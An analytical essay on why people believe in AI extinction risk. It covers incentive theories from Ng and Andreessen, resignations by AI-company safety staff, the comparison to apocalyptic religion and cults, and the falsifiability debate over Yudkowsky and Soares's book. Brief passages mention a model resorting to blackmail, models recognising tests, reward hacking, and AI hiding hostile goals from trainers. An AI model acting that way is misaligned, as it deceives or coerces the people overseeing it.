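Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his online machine learning courses, asked what people gain by spreading fear of AI, whereas Valentine and his readers argued about what that fear does to the people who feel it. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in his newsletter The Batch on 30 October 2024, Ng tried to explain why some people who know a great deal about AI still warn of human extinction, which he considers closer to science fiction than to science. He had complained the previous year, in a letter titled *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, that these warnings were discouraging young people from entering the field.

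### The rewards on Ng's list

Ng first says that companies that train large models have pushed governments towards regulation that burdens competitors and would hurt developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. Sacks accused Anthropic of this kind of regulatory capture. An executive who helped bring in such rules by warning of extinction would gain from them even if he didn't believe the warning.

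This motive can explain only what companies do, since a professor has no competitors to burden. Whether it fits a particular company depends on what the company asks for. A licensing scheme might protect the leading firms, but a halt to all training of larger models would hurt them most. Some requests fit either motive. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and Altman had backed the plan. A slowdown would cost both companies sales, but it might keep smaller rivals from catching up.

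Alarm can also impress investors. Ng writes that a technology that could destroy the world sounds as if it must be worth a lot. Weiss-Blatt had made the same point in Techdirt, borrowing a comparison from the writer Joseph Bernstein. Bernstein had argued that panic about disinformation on Facebook helped the company sell advertising, because advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. Mind War's *Chatbot Doomerism* connects the dramatic predictions made about AI in 2026 with plans by Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, to sell shares to the public.

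Investors may like to hear that a product is powerful, but they have less reason to like hearing that its maker can't control it. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied to him publicly, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he added that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) points out that Anthropic was then three weeks from filing the prospectus for its share sale. Given their content and timing, it is hard to believe that Hubinger's remarks were marketing.

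Attention is the most widely available reward, and Ng calls fear an easy way to get it. The 150 million views of Coxon's post seem to confirm this. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that others had already given the same warning and their versions had not spread in the same way. Sounding the alarm is therefore unlikely to make someone famous, although people do pursue fame against poor odds.

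Ng also describes the appeal of playing the saviour, as when a company says its competitors' AI is dangerous but its own will be safe. He thinks legislators can play the part too, by passing laws to protect people from extinction. A saviour needs a remedy as well as a danger, so the role suits Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, much better than Yudkowsky, who thinks nobody has a remedy. New safety rules also create work for businesses that help AI companies comply with them, and Ng accuses a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, of having this kind of conflict of interest.

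These rewards could all tempt someone who doesn't believe in the danger, but Ng's last mechanism affects people who do. He has seen people start with mild statements about AI, receive some attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. They then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said before, which psychologists call commitment and consistency bias. For example, a researcher who has told audiences for three years that the risk is 30% will find it embarrassing to conclude that it is 3%.

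Ng gives no names or numbers for this pattern, and it is hard to identify from outside. AI improved enormously in these years, so a person following the news might also have become more alarmed with each interview. Outsiders can distinguish such a person from someone responding to the rewards for alarm only when the news is reassuring. Kokotajlo passed that test in 2025, when he moved his forecasts later and said he was glad to do so.

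Ng puts limited weight on the list. He says the motives behind a particular person's actions are hard to guess, so he usually argues about what a policy would do and rarely about who supports it. He finds motives useful mainly for empathizing with people and predicting what they will do. He also thinks people should state their own motives, and says he strongly favours open source, which is one of the things he says alarmists want to regulate.

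### Baptists, bootleggers and donors

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made a broader and much ruder version of the argument in June 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) borrows two characters, the Baptist and the bootlegger, from economists who study reform movements. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was destroying society. Bootleggers made fortunes because the ban closed their legal competitors. Andreessen's AI Baptists sincerely believe in the danger: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation shielded a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source rivals.

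Andreessen, whose own firm invests in technology start-ups, says the bootleggers tend to win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and he says the same banks are now much larger. Even if he is right about their size, the example only shows how the reform turned out. It isn't evidence that the reformers were wrong about the banks, or that they wanted anything other than what they said.

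Andreessen then stretches the second category to include some apparent Baptists, arguing that universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to attack AI. He describes a profession of safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers who are "paid to be doomers". But a bootlegger gains from the law, whereas a salaried researcher gains when the problem looks serious enough to study, which is also true of earthquake researchers. His evidence is also thin. The scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of its links to people supposedly paid to attack AI. It led to Stanford researchers who already had jobs there and had started a project on AI's benefits as well as its dangers. They had found many benefits.

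Andreessen has two further explanations for the sincere believers. One is that they belong to something like a cult. The other concerns status and comes from the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." A scientist who says his invention may end the world is also claiming to have invented something tremendous. That could apply to Hinton or to an engineer at OpenAI, but not to Yudkowsky, who did not invent modern AI.

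A related claim is that wealthy donors built the field. Weiss-Blatt reports in Techdirt that in 2015 a $10 million donation from Elon Musk launched the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 petition for a pause. She also reports that the Musk Foundation supplied 3.5 million of the institute's 4 million euros in funding in 2021. Musk had compared work on AI to "summoning the demon", and Weiss-Blatt thinks the institute's mission follows from his fear.

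A donor can have this effect without asking anyone to lie. Suppose a rich man becomes convinced of some danger and pays fifty people to study it. He will tend to hire people who already take it seriously, and a journalist who later looks for experts will find fifty of them. Their number depends more on his wealth than on the evidence. Donations may well explain the size of the field and which dangers its researchers study, but they don't explain how the donor came to be worried before the field existed, or why Bengio joined so late.

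### Marketing and conviction

Ng's list and Andreessen's two characters mix up faked alarm with real alarm that rewards have strengthened. Someone who is faking should say different things in private, fall silent when the rewards stop, and refuse to make serious sacrifices for the cause. Someone whose real fear has been strengthened by rewards will say much the same thing in private and may make large sacrifices. Their bias would show up in their estimates, which would drift towards whatever their audience rewards.

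Alarm about AI became less fashionable after 2023, which provided a rough test of this view. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Matteo Wong (The Atlantic, 2025) describes technology executives whose warnings had served as marketing and lobbying, and who later talked about the threat from China instead. The public lost interest too. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) recalls that people began using AI to plan their children's birthday parties and stopped discussing the end of the world, while Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, kept warning about it.

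The executives seem to have been marketing and Soares seems to have meant what he said, but there are other readings. Coxon says executives still admit their fear in private. If so, their public silence was insincere, rather than their warnings. Soares works for an organisation that exists because of the danger, so his job and the consistency bias Ng describes both gave him reasons to keep warning about it. His persistence is good evidence that he wasn't chasing headlines, but not that his estimate is free of bias.

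### People who paid for their warnings

Andreessen suggests a better test, which is to "watch their actions, not their words". He was criticizing people who warn about AI while building or funding it. But some people who warn about AI have given up money or risked it, and their cases count against the view that money explains the belief.

Soares told Wong that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. If he is wrong and doesn't change course, he will be poor in old age. But this is weaker evidence that he believes in doom than it looks, because a person who doesn't save has more to spend now and can start again next year. People may also stop saving for other reasons. Schrager (2026) reports in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* that Musk has predicted AI will create such abundance that in a decade or two nobody will need to save. Soares's decision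 not to save therefore shows that he expects an enormous change, but we have only his word that he expects catastrophe rather than abundance.

Kokotajlo's choice was harder to reverse. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing staff to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize it or even mention that the agreement existed. The journalist Kelsey Piper saw the document, and Willison reproduces her description on his blog. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all the equity in the company they had already earned, which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused while this condition was still in force. OpenAI dropped it after Piper's report.

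Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic by leaving after four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that employees had to stay for six months before their shares became theirs to keep. If he had wanted the money, he could have waited two more months and published the same post. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He also left the AI industry, at 27, after three years of research on training models.

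He did keep his shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before, so a suspicious reader could say that his warning advertised the power of a product he still partly owned. But he had accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", and a government that took him seriously would probably have restricted both. His shares gave him a reason to hope that his post would excite investors but fail to persuade politicians. It seems unlikely that someone who had just left the industry would want that.

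David Robinson's case is less clear. He worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October 2026 he explained in The Atlantic why he had quit. He argued that OpenAI had prospered by trial and error, but that this was becoming too dangerous as AI grew more capable. He said AI companies should learn from nuclear power stations, where several layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its security and working more with outside testers.

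After that long at the company, Robinson had probably received much of his equity already. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes how readers reacted to this. One person wanted a rule that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience must disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Someone on the forum Hacker News imagined Robinson saying that he had made enough money in AI and could now speak freely about it.

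The demand for disclosure is reasonable, and meeting it would make these cases much easier to judge. But the joke undermines the theory that money produces alarm. If Robinson had to become rich before he could afford to criticize OpenAI, then he had been keeping quiet for financial reasons. His tone doesn't fit a search for attention very well either. He recommends the procedures of nuclear power stations, and there are surer ways to get attention than that. One admirer praised the essay for treating safety practically, as a subject with an existing literature and good practice to copy from other industries.

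None of these acts rules out status as a motive. People admire someone who resigns over a principle they share, and Coxon became famous within days. An employee might give up shares to gain reputation and consider the exchange worthwhile. A secret sacrifice would be better evidence against a status motive, but nobody could cite it because nobody would know about it.

### Why sincerity is not accuracy

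Giving up money can be strong evidence that a person's warnings about AI are sincere. Suppose an observer thinks a man who warns about AI is equally likely to be a believer or a marketer. Suppose also that one believer in ten would give up valuable shares over the issue, but only one marketer in a thousand would. If the man gives up his shares, the odds that he is a believer rise from even to 100 to 1. The numbers are invented, but any large difference between the two groups has a similar effect.

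A resignation from an AI company may not be evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. If believers are equally willing to resign whether or not their belief is true, a resignation shows only that the person is a believer. Founders who put their life savings into a company that failed were sincere too. A resignation is evidence about AI only to the extent that people inside the companies are more likely to become believers when the danger is real, which depends on what they can see from inside.

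Their jobs did equip them to judge some questions. Robinson watched a dozen launches from inside, so he was well placed to judge whether OpenAI left enough time for care. Coxon told Axios that models now often recognize when someone is testing them, a claim other researchers can check. Neither man's job showed him what will happen by the end of the decade, and losing his shares doesn't make Coxon's forecast easier to test. The News International mentions that forecast together with one from Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher who put the chance of extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%, and comments that such predictions are impossible to test.

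Resignations also give a misleading picture of opinion inside the companies, because newspapers don't report on employees who decide that the danger is small and keep working. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) records that several more of OpenAI's safety leaders left in the summer of 2026, but people leave jobs for many reasons, and an unexplained departure can't be counted as a warning. An employee who is worried may also stay, as Hubinger did.

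### What silence is worth

The exit agreement that Kokotajlo refused was a direct payment for silence, and owning shares can also encourage silence, though less strongly. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 in a dispute over how the company was run. Almost all the staff signed a letter threatening to quit unless he came back. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that a more commercial OpenAI would make their equity worth millions of dollars. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI later fired, did not sign the letter and said there had been pressure to do so.

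People who speak out may worry about their jobs as well as their shares. The day before Robinson's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that three alignment and safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist until July, objected that the kind of information mattered a great deal. Whoever was right, colleagues thinking of going public now had another reason to be careful.

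Employees can also find respectable reasons to stay. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he thought people there were sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pushing ahead. This is also motivated reasoning, and it leads worried people to keep building AI.

The sums on the AI industry's side are far larger. Mind War put the expected combined value of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX at over $2 trillion by the end of 2026. Just 0.01% of that is $200 million, roughly forty times what the Future of Life Institute had available to spend in 2021. Musk has had money on both sides, since SpaceX later bought his AI company for $250 billion.

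These figures should be read with care because they compare the value of three companies, one of which also builds rockets, with the annual budget of a single nonprofit five years earlier. The AI safety field as a whole spends much more than that budget. A company's value also isn't money set aside to reward people who are calm about AI risk, and if Ng is right about investors, some of that value may even come from alarm.

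Comparing what individuals stand to gain or lose makes more sense. An employee who owns one hundred-thousandth of a trillion-dollar company has $10 million at stake, and would lose much of it if governments stopped the company from training new models. A nonprofit researcher would lose their salary if donors decided that the danger was imaginary. Money could therefore plausibly raise the risk estimates of people at advocacy groups and lower those of people at AI companies, or at least discourage company employees from stating their estimates in public. Most of the advocates who have given up something measurable came from AI companies, where they had a financial incentive to keep quiet.

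## The view that the movement works like an apocalyptic religion

People can gain money and status by raising alarm about almost anything, so those incentives don't explain why people became alarmed about AI in particular. Critics who compare the movement to an apocalyptic religion try to explain that. They say the belief has a day of reckoning, a being of almost unlimited power, a choice between paradise and destruction, and a few people who saw it coming. Stories with these elements have appealed to people for more than two thousand years. If belief in AI risk spread because it has them too, its popularity is little evidence that AI is dangerous.

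### An old story about the end

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison at book length in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He studied popular books by roboticists and inventors such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to copy their minds into machines and live for ever. Geraci found that these books follow the same sequence as ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The writers feel out of place in a corrupt present, expect it to end soon, and believe that the saved will then live in a perfect world in perfect bodies. The ancient writers blamed sin and oppression and believed God guaranteed the change, while the modern ones blamed slow, perishable bodies and believed the growth of computing power guaranteed it.

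Geraci's subjects were mostly optimists. AI risk advocates tell a similar story but expect it to end badly unless someone solves the alignment problem first. Geraci was also more interested in how the story helped the people telling it, such as by winning prestige and funding for robotics, than in whether their forecasts were right.

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, argued that the belief was wrong in a 2016 talk called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". He began with ordinary objections, such as that intelligence doesn't guarantee power, since a person can struggle to get a cat into a carrier. He then turned to what he called outside arguments, which concern the believers. If people in robes invite you to their remote compound and you can't find a flaw in anything they tell you, he thinks you should still stay out, because what you know about people in compounds is better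 evidence than your failure to win the debate.

Cegłowski's list of the belief's attractions explains the title of his talk. He finds the belief grandiose because it makes the fate of billions of future people depend on a few clever people alive now. He says it also offers atheists a god that they expect engineers to build, and suits programmers who enjoy hard puzzles and would rather not wait for experiments. He thinks clever people are especially susceptible to these attractions because they are used to trusting arguments they can't refute.

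Cegłowski's rule works very well for avoiding cults, but it depends on who holds the belief, and that has changed since 2016. Hinton and Bengio, for example, had not yet begun to warn the public then. Anyone applying the rule today would have to weigh how odd the early believers were against how ordinary many of the later ones are.

In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who once helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace seven overlapping movements back to twentieth-century eugenics. The movements are transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose initials make up the name. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society, popularized the word "transhumanism" and wanted a religion without a god. Gebru and Torres argue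 that the wish to perfect the human race has become a wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever a human mind can. They think engineers should instead build systems with narrow purposes, which they can test.

The claim that concern about AI risk descends from transhumanism fits Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who took part in transhumanist mailing lists in the 1990s, but not Hinton or Bengio, who came from research on neural networks. An idea's origins are also weak evidence about whether it is true. People still accept correlation coefficients even though several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists.

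Torres has better evidence that the hope and the fear are connected. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), Torres lists people who warned about AGI and also helped to bring it closer. Yudkowsky co-founded an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they founded the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis asked the investor Peter Thiel for money at the event, and Thiel gave $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who calls AI by far the biggest risk of the century, invested in DeepMind and later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Torres thinks many of these people reasoned that somebody would build AGI eventually and that it should be them.

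People who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe and still help to build it do resemble figures from religious history. They also resemble Leo Szilard, the physicist who feared a German atomic bomb and urged the United States to build one first. People can fairly criticize that decision, but Szilard was right that the bomb would work.

In "Varieties of Doom" (2025), John David Pressman, who writes about language models, ties the rationalist outlook to a more personal motive, the quest to defeat death. Many early rationalists hoped that a friendly superintelligence would end ageing, and the hero of Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter story sets out to abolish death. Someone with that hope stands to lose thousands of years of life if AI goes wrong, where most people would lose a few decades. This may explain why the subject feels so enormous to them, but not why they want to slow AI down. If wishful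 thinking about immortality drove their views, they should want the companies to go faster, since a 50-year-old who is counting on AI to save him from death might well die during a long pause.

Pressman also complains that "doom" covers several outcomes, from people feeling useless beside machines to everyone dying, and that believers who give up one of these fears can move their anxiety to another, so arguments rarely change their minds. Andreessen more bluntly places the movement in a long Western tradition of apocalypse cults and says its members can't tell him what would prove them wrong.

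### Could any evidence count against it?

Andreessen made this complaint in a few lines, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) turned it into a detailed argument. The three run Mechanize, a company that hopes to eventually automate all valuable work in the economy. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares that they treat as the closest thing the movement has to a standard text.

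The book concerns gradient descent, the method engineers use to train AI. A program makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside a system so that its outputs score better. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system trained this way may end up wanting things that have little to do with the score. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced a species that loves ice cream. They expect a powerful AI to have equally unpredictable wants and to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

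Barnett and colleagues object that the chapter making this case contains a dialogue between imaginary aliens and a long story about an imaginary AI called Mink, but almost no research on real systems. They also reject the analogy between evolution and training, because evolution can alter only the genome, which holds nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like an upbringing. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

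They posted the essay on their company's website, and a reader reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a long argument followed. In reply to the point about evolution, one commenter wrote that engineers don't choose each adjustment by hand. They pick a simple scoring rule and see what works, the commenter argued, and a rule that simple would easily fit into DNA. Unlike most theological disputes, this one is technical, and people could settle parts of it by experiment.

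The charge is mainly about how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence. Barnett and colleagues want the theory to make a prediction about today's systems, and a failed prediction to count against it. They admit it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares won't accept such a test. The two reply that friendly chatbots were trained by companies to act that way, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they want, yet they count bad behaviour as support for the theory. An online appendix to the book lists six cases, including a model that resorted to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

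Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker's home-made cookies are part of a plot to poison the office. Such a plot is possible, but nobody should believe in it without specific evidence of murderous intent. They add that the bad behaviour on the list is human rather than alien, citing Hitler as an example. They wrote this in November 2025, before the more serious AI incidents of 2026.

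They use "theology" to mean a way of arguing that builds long chains of reasoning about beings nobody has observed, relies on parables to explain its points, and ends with a choice between total safety and total extinction. They don't use the word to mean "wrong". They wouldn't call belief in a flat Earth theological, for example, because people got that idea from looking at the ground.

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky himself explained to the rationalist community a rule of probability that helps in judging the complaint about evidence. If seeing something would make you more confident of a theory, looking for it and not finding it must make you less confident. Suppose someone gives even odds that current training methods produce dangerous goals, and expects safety tests to turn up blackmail 90% of the time if they do and 60% of the time if they don't. Finding blackmail raises their probability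 from 50% to 60%, and finding none lowers it to 20%. So anyone who cites the blackmail as evidence for the theory has to accept that clean tests would have counted against it, perhaps heavily.

The same rule partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. A dangerous system may be almost as likely as a safe one to give a friendly answer about holiday plans, so such an answer would be weak evidence either way. It is therefore legitimate to treat friendly chats and failed safety tests differently. In the cookie comparison, we trust the colleague because we have met many colleagues and almost none were poisoners, but nobody has met a superintelligence. Still, if clean tests would not have changed Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate, the six cases are only illustrations, and Barnett and colleagues are right that the theory does not depend on evidence from today's systems.

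### Arguments about what hasn't happened yet

Several readers on the forum thought the demand for data was misplaced. One argued that some dangers will not appear until systems are very capable, so people have to reason about them in advance. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a future AI may find it too. The reader added that when researchers produce such behaviour in the laboratory, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial.

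S.K.'s *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* replies to that essay passage by passage. S.K. points out that no existing model could survive without people or seize power, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by acting on them now. Both sides should therefore expect to have seen no rebellions so far. This answers the cookie argument but concedes much of the original charge, because on this view the clearest test of the theory comes too late for anyone to use the result.

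Optimists face the same difficulty. Barnett and colleagues expect engineers to make AI safe as they made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions and fixing what goes wrong. They point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. That is good evidence about systems that people can switch off, but nobody can test today whether the fixes will hold in a system that could overpower its makers.

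Yudkowsky has long argued that it can be easier to predict where a process ends than how it gets there. Anyone can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves. We are confident about the grandmaster, though, because we have watched many such games. A theory of intelligence that supports near-certainty about extinction should also have made some successful predictions on smaller questions.

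Advocates sometimes say that Yudkowsky's institute foresaw how modern AI would go wrong. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues disputed this with a 1998 experiment, in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for heading towards the goal and didn't penalize it for heading away, so it rode in circles collecting rewards. The researchers published this two years before the institute existed. The institute was right to worry about machines that exploit badly chosen rewards, but specialists already knew about the problem.

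Another reader thought Barnett and colleagues had attacked the wrong claim. This reader wrote that an AI doesn't need alien desires to be dangerous, because a single human with superhuman intelligence and ordinary selfishness would be dangerous enough. A defender of the essay answered that this may be true, but it is a different argument from the book's, and someone should make it separately.

The defender is right. The near-certainty, the single chance and the sharp line between before and after are features of Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the argument. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% and thinks ordinary testing will lower it has few of the habits that Barnett and colleagues call theological. Their charge is therefore much weaker against moderate advocates than against the most famous ones.

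The forum spent at least as long on people's financial motives, which are not evidence about whether gradient descent resembles evolution. One reader found the arguments reasonable but couldn't take them in good faith from people whose business depends on AI replacing human work. Another replied that Yudkowsky's institute pays him $600,000 a year, which would probably stop if he announced that the danger was small. One of the essay's three authors conceded that he stands to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky does. He said he had argued for them since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company, and that people's friends influence them more than money does. Yudkowsky said he was once given cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind.

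### What happened when the flood didn't come

Critics often predict that the movement will survive its own failed forecasts, as doomsday cults supposedly do. The idea comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. She believed aliens had told her that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and their paid observers pretended to believe so they could join the group.

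No saucers came. Early that morning Martin received a new message, saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, the believers had avoided publicity until then but now contacted the newspapers themselves and tried to win converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with the facts. He argued that people who had staked so much on the belief couldn't bear to drop it, so they looked for new believers to reassure them.

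In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Thomas Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that its central claims were false. The group had been seeking converts for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's chief followers, sent out announcements of the flood. The psychologists wrote that apparently nobody had published the first one, but Kelly found it in a magazine from September 1954. The psychologists' own notes describe believers trying hard to convert five visiting teenagers before the flood was due.

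The psychologists also described similar events differently depending on the date. In early December, Martin and a friend spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery plot salesman who came to the house. The psychologists treat this as part of a period when the group made little effort to recruit. On 18 December, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, which they present as a sign of new zeal. The reported number of believers also changed. In the 1956 book, only eight of the 33 people who came to meetings in Michigan were heavily committed, but a year later Festinger wrote that the whole group of 25 to 30 had believed completely.

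Worse, the researchers helped cause the events they reported. Martin's followers believed Riecken was a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. After the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. When he returned and said he no longer had doubts, Martin cheered up and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer faked messages from aliens. The researchers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

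The group then fell apart. In 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up. She later had a long career as a psychic, and her later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy. Kelly adds that researchers who watched other groups wait for the end of the world generally failed to find the pattern Festinger had described. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), he disputes the wider claim that such groups usually survive. Scholars had often studied the survivors, because a group that collapses in a week leaves little to study. Of five groups that one influential review counted as survivors, Kelly found that two had collapsed at once and a third had lost many of its members.

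Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly concentrates too much on recruiting. Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the flood failed to come, and Gulyas thinks the theory of cognitive dissonance is less damaged than Kelly suggests. Kelly thinks that by Festinger's own standard only belief in the specific prophecy should count. Both can be right, because the leading believers gave up the predicted date but continued to believe in the aliens.

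Critics of AI risk should therefore stop citing the book as proof that believers grow more fervent when they are wrong. The corrected story still supports a criticism, because AI forecasters could also drop a date and keep predicting catastrophe. But changing a date isn't always an excuse. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI surpasses humans by 2030, 40% that it does so later and 20% that it never does. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2030, she should raise the chance of "later" to 67% and the chance of "never" to 33%. She is right to move the date, provided she also becomes more doubtful that it will ever happen. A forecaster who keeps moving the date but leaves "never" at 20% is behaving more like Martin.

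The timing of a revision also matters. In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecasts to later dates well before the original dates had passed, whereas Martin revised hers only after the saucers had failed to arrive at several predicted times.

### Cults near the community

For some people who have lived among rationalists, the word "cult" is close to a literal description. Ozy Brennan, a member of the community, interviewed ten people connected with its troubled groups for Asterisk. The best known of these groups is the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists with links to six violent deaths. Another, Black Lotus, was a camp at the Burning Man festival run by a man whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist, using ideas from a role-playing game. At Leverage Research, a private institute, some staff came to believe in demons, and rival factions used occult rituals against one another.

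The journalist Max Read, an outsider, calls rationalism "a breeding ground for so many cult-like objects". Brennan thinks some of the community's virtues help explain why such groups form. Rationalists admire people who act on whatever follows from their beliefs, even when it is strange. They also distrust conventional experts, so newcomers who can't work everything out for themselves may look for someone wiser to follow. Jessica Taylor, who knew people in two of the groups, told Brennan that such people do hand over their thinking, "but not to the typical authorities".

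Fear of AI contributes too. Many rationalists believe that humanity may soon die out, but lack the skills to do anything about it. Some attach themselves to any group that promises they can help prevent it. Others spend hours examining their own psychology, hoping to remove whatever is stopping them from helping. With so much at stake, an argument about who washed the dishes can seem to affect humanity's whole future. One interviewee thought that the Zizians also saw a gunfight with the police as no more serious than an argument about the dishes.

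The cases of the Zizians, Black Lotus and Leverage are evidence that believing in an imminent catastrophe can harm people, especially isolated people with nowhere else to go. They are much weaker evidence about why people hold the belief. Worry about AI made many of these people feel that more was at stake, but most of the harm came from ideas about other things. Brennan attributes the Zizians' violence to an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, under which they should always escalate when someone threatened them. The leader of Black Lotus taught that everyone is secretly selfish, and Leverage had a grand theory of the mind.

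Brennan offers a rough comparison group in Benton House, an early rationalist household whose members also believed they were doing something vital for the future. One of them, Mike Blume, arrived depressed and unemployed. He got himself out of bed by thinking about the fate of the universe, learned to program, and now has an ordinary job and gives money to charity. People in the healthier groups wrote, learned to drive and found work, while those in the worst ones analysed one another for hours. The groups had similar hopes and fears, so their different outcomes probably came from how they lived.

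Nobody knows whether the community produces more of these groups than other communities do. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen, including some that did little harm. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, just more interesting to read about. To check, someone would have to count similar groups among, say, musicians or yoga teachers in the same region, and find out how many people each scene contains.

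Brennan advises members to be more skeptical of a chain of reasoning the longer and more abstract it is, particularly if it concludes that one thing matters so much that nothing else does. Barnett and colleagues would probably agree. Brennan still credits rationalists with being among the first to warn about AI, so a person can take the complaint about long arguments seriously without thinking that it disproves the danger.

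### Which past warnings are a fair comparison?

The comparison to apocalyptic religion is persuasive in large part because people have predicted the end of the world hundreds of times and have always been wrong. If AI risk is another such prediction, a sensible person will ignore it.

However, part of the resemblance comes from the subject itself. Anyone warning of extinction has to say that the world might end. If they think it could happen soon and that people can prevent it, they will also say that the present is a turning point and that what we do now decides everything. They would say these things whether or not the warning was true. Better evidence that the movement works like a religion would be features that a true warning doesn't need, such as obedience to a leader, contempt for doubters, or a habit of reinterpreting every result as a success. One of Yudkowsky's critics on the Effective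 Altruism Forum complained that he shows "withering contempt" even for people on his side. But many people who share his worry disagree with him openly and often.

The perfect record of failure is also less informative than it looks. People can only look back on extinction warnings that failed, so the record can't show how often such warnings are true. Suppose that the inhabitants of a thousand planets each receive one warning of total extinction, and that the warning is right on 300 of the planets. The people on the other 700 would find only false alarms in their histories, exactly as they would if the warnings had been wrong everywhere.

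This argument doesn't apply to the many religious prophets who predicted events that would have left witnesses. Martin, for example, expected the saucers to save some people from the flood she predicted. We can check such predictions, and they were wrong. The argument removes one reason for dismissing extinction warnings, but it doesn't give us a reason to believe them. We still have to judge them partly by how warnings of smaller disasters turned out.

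Advocates prefer to compare AI's potential effect on humans to the effect humans have had on less intelligent species, driving many to extinction, often without meaning to. Optimists compare AI to railways and electricity, which frightened people but turned out well. Each comparison rests on a real similarity, but they lead to different answers, so the choice of comparison largely determines the answer. The fairest comparison may be with past warnings from technically trained people about a specific mechanism of harm, some of which proved right and others wrong.

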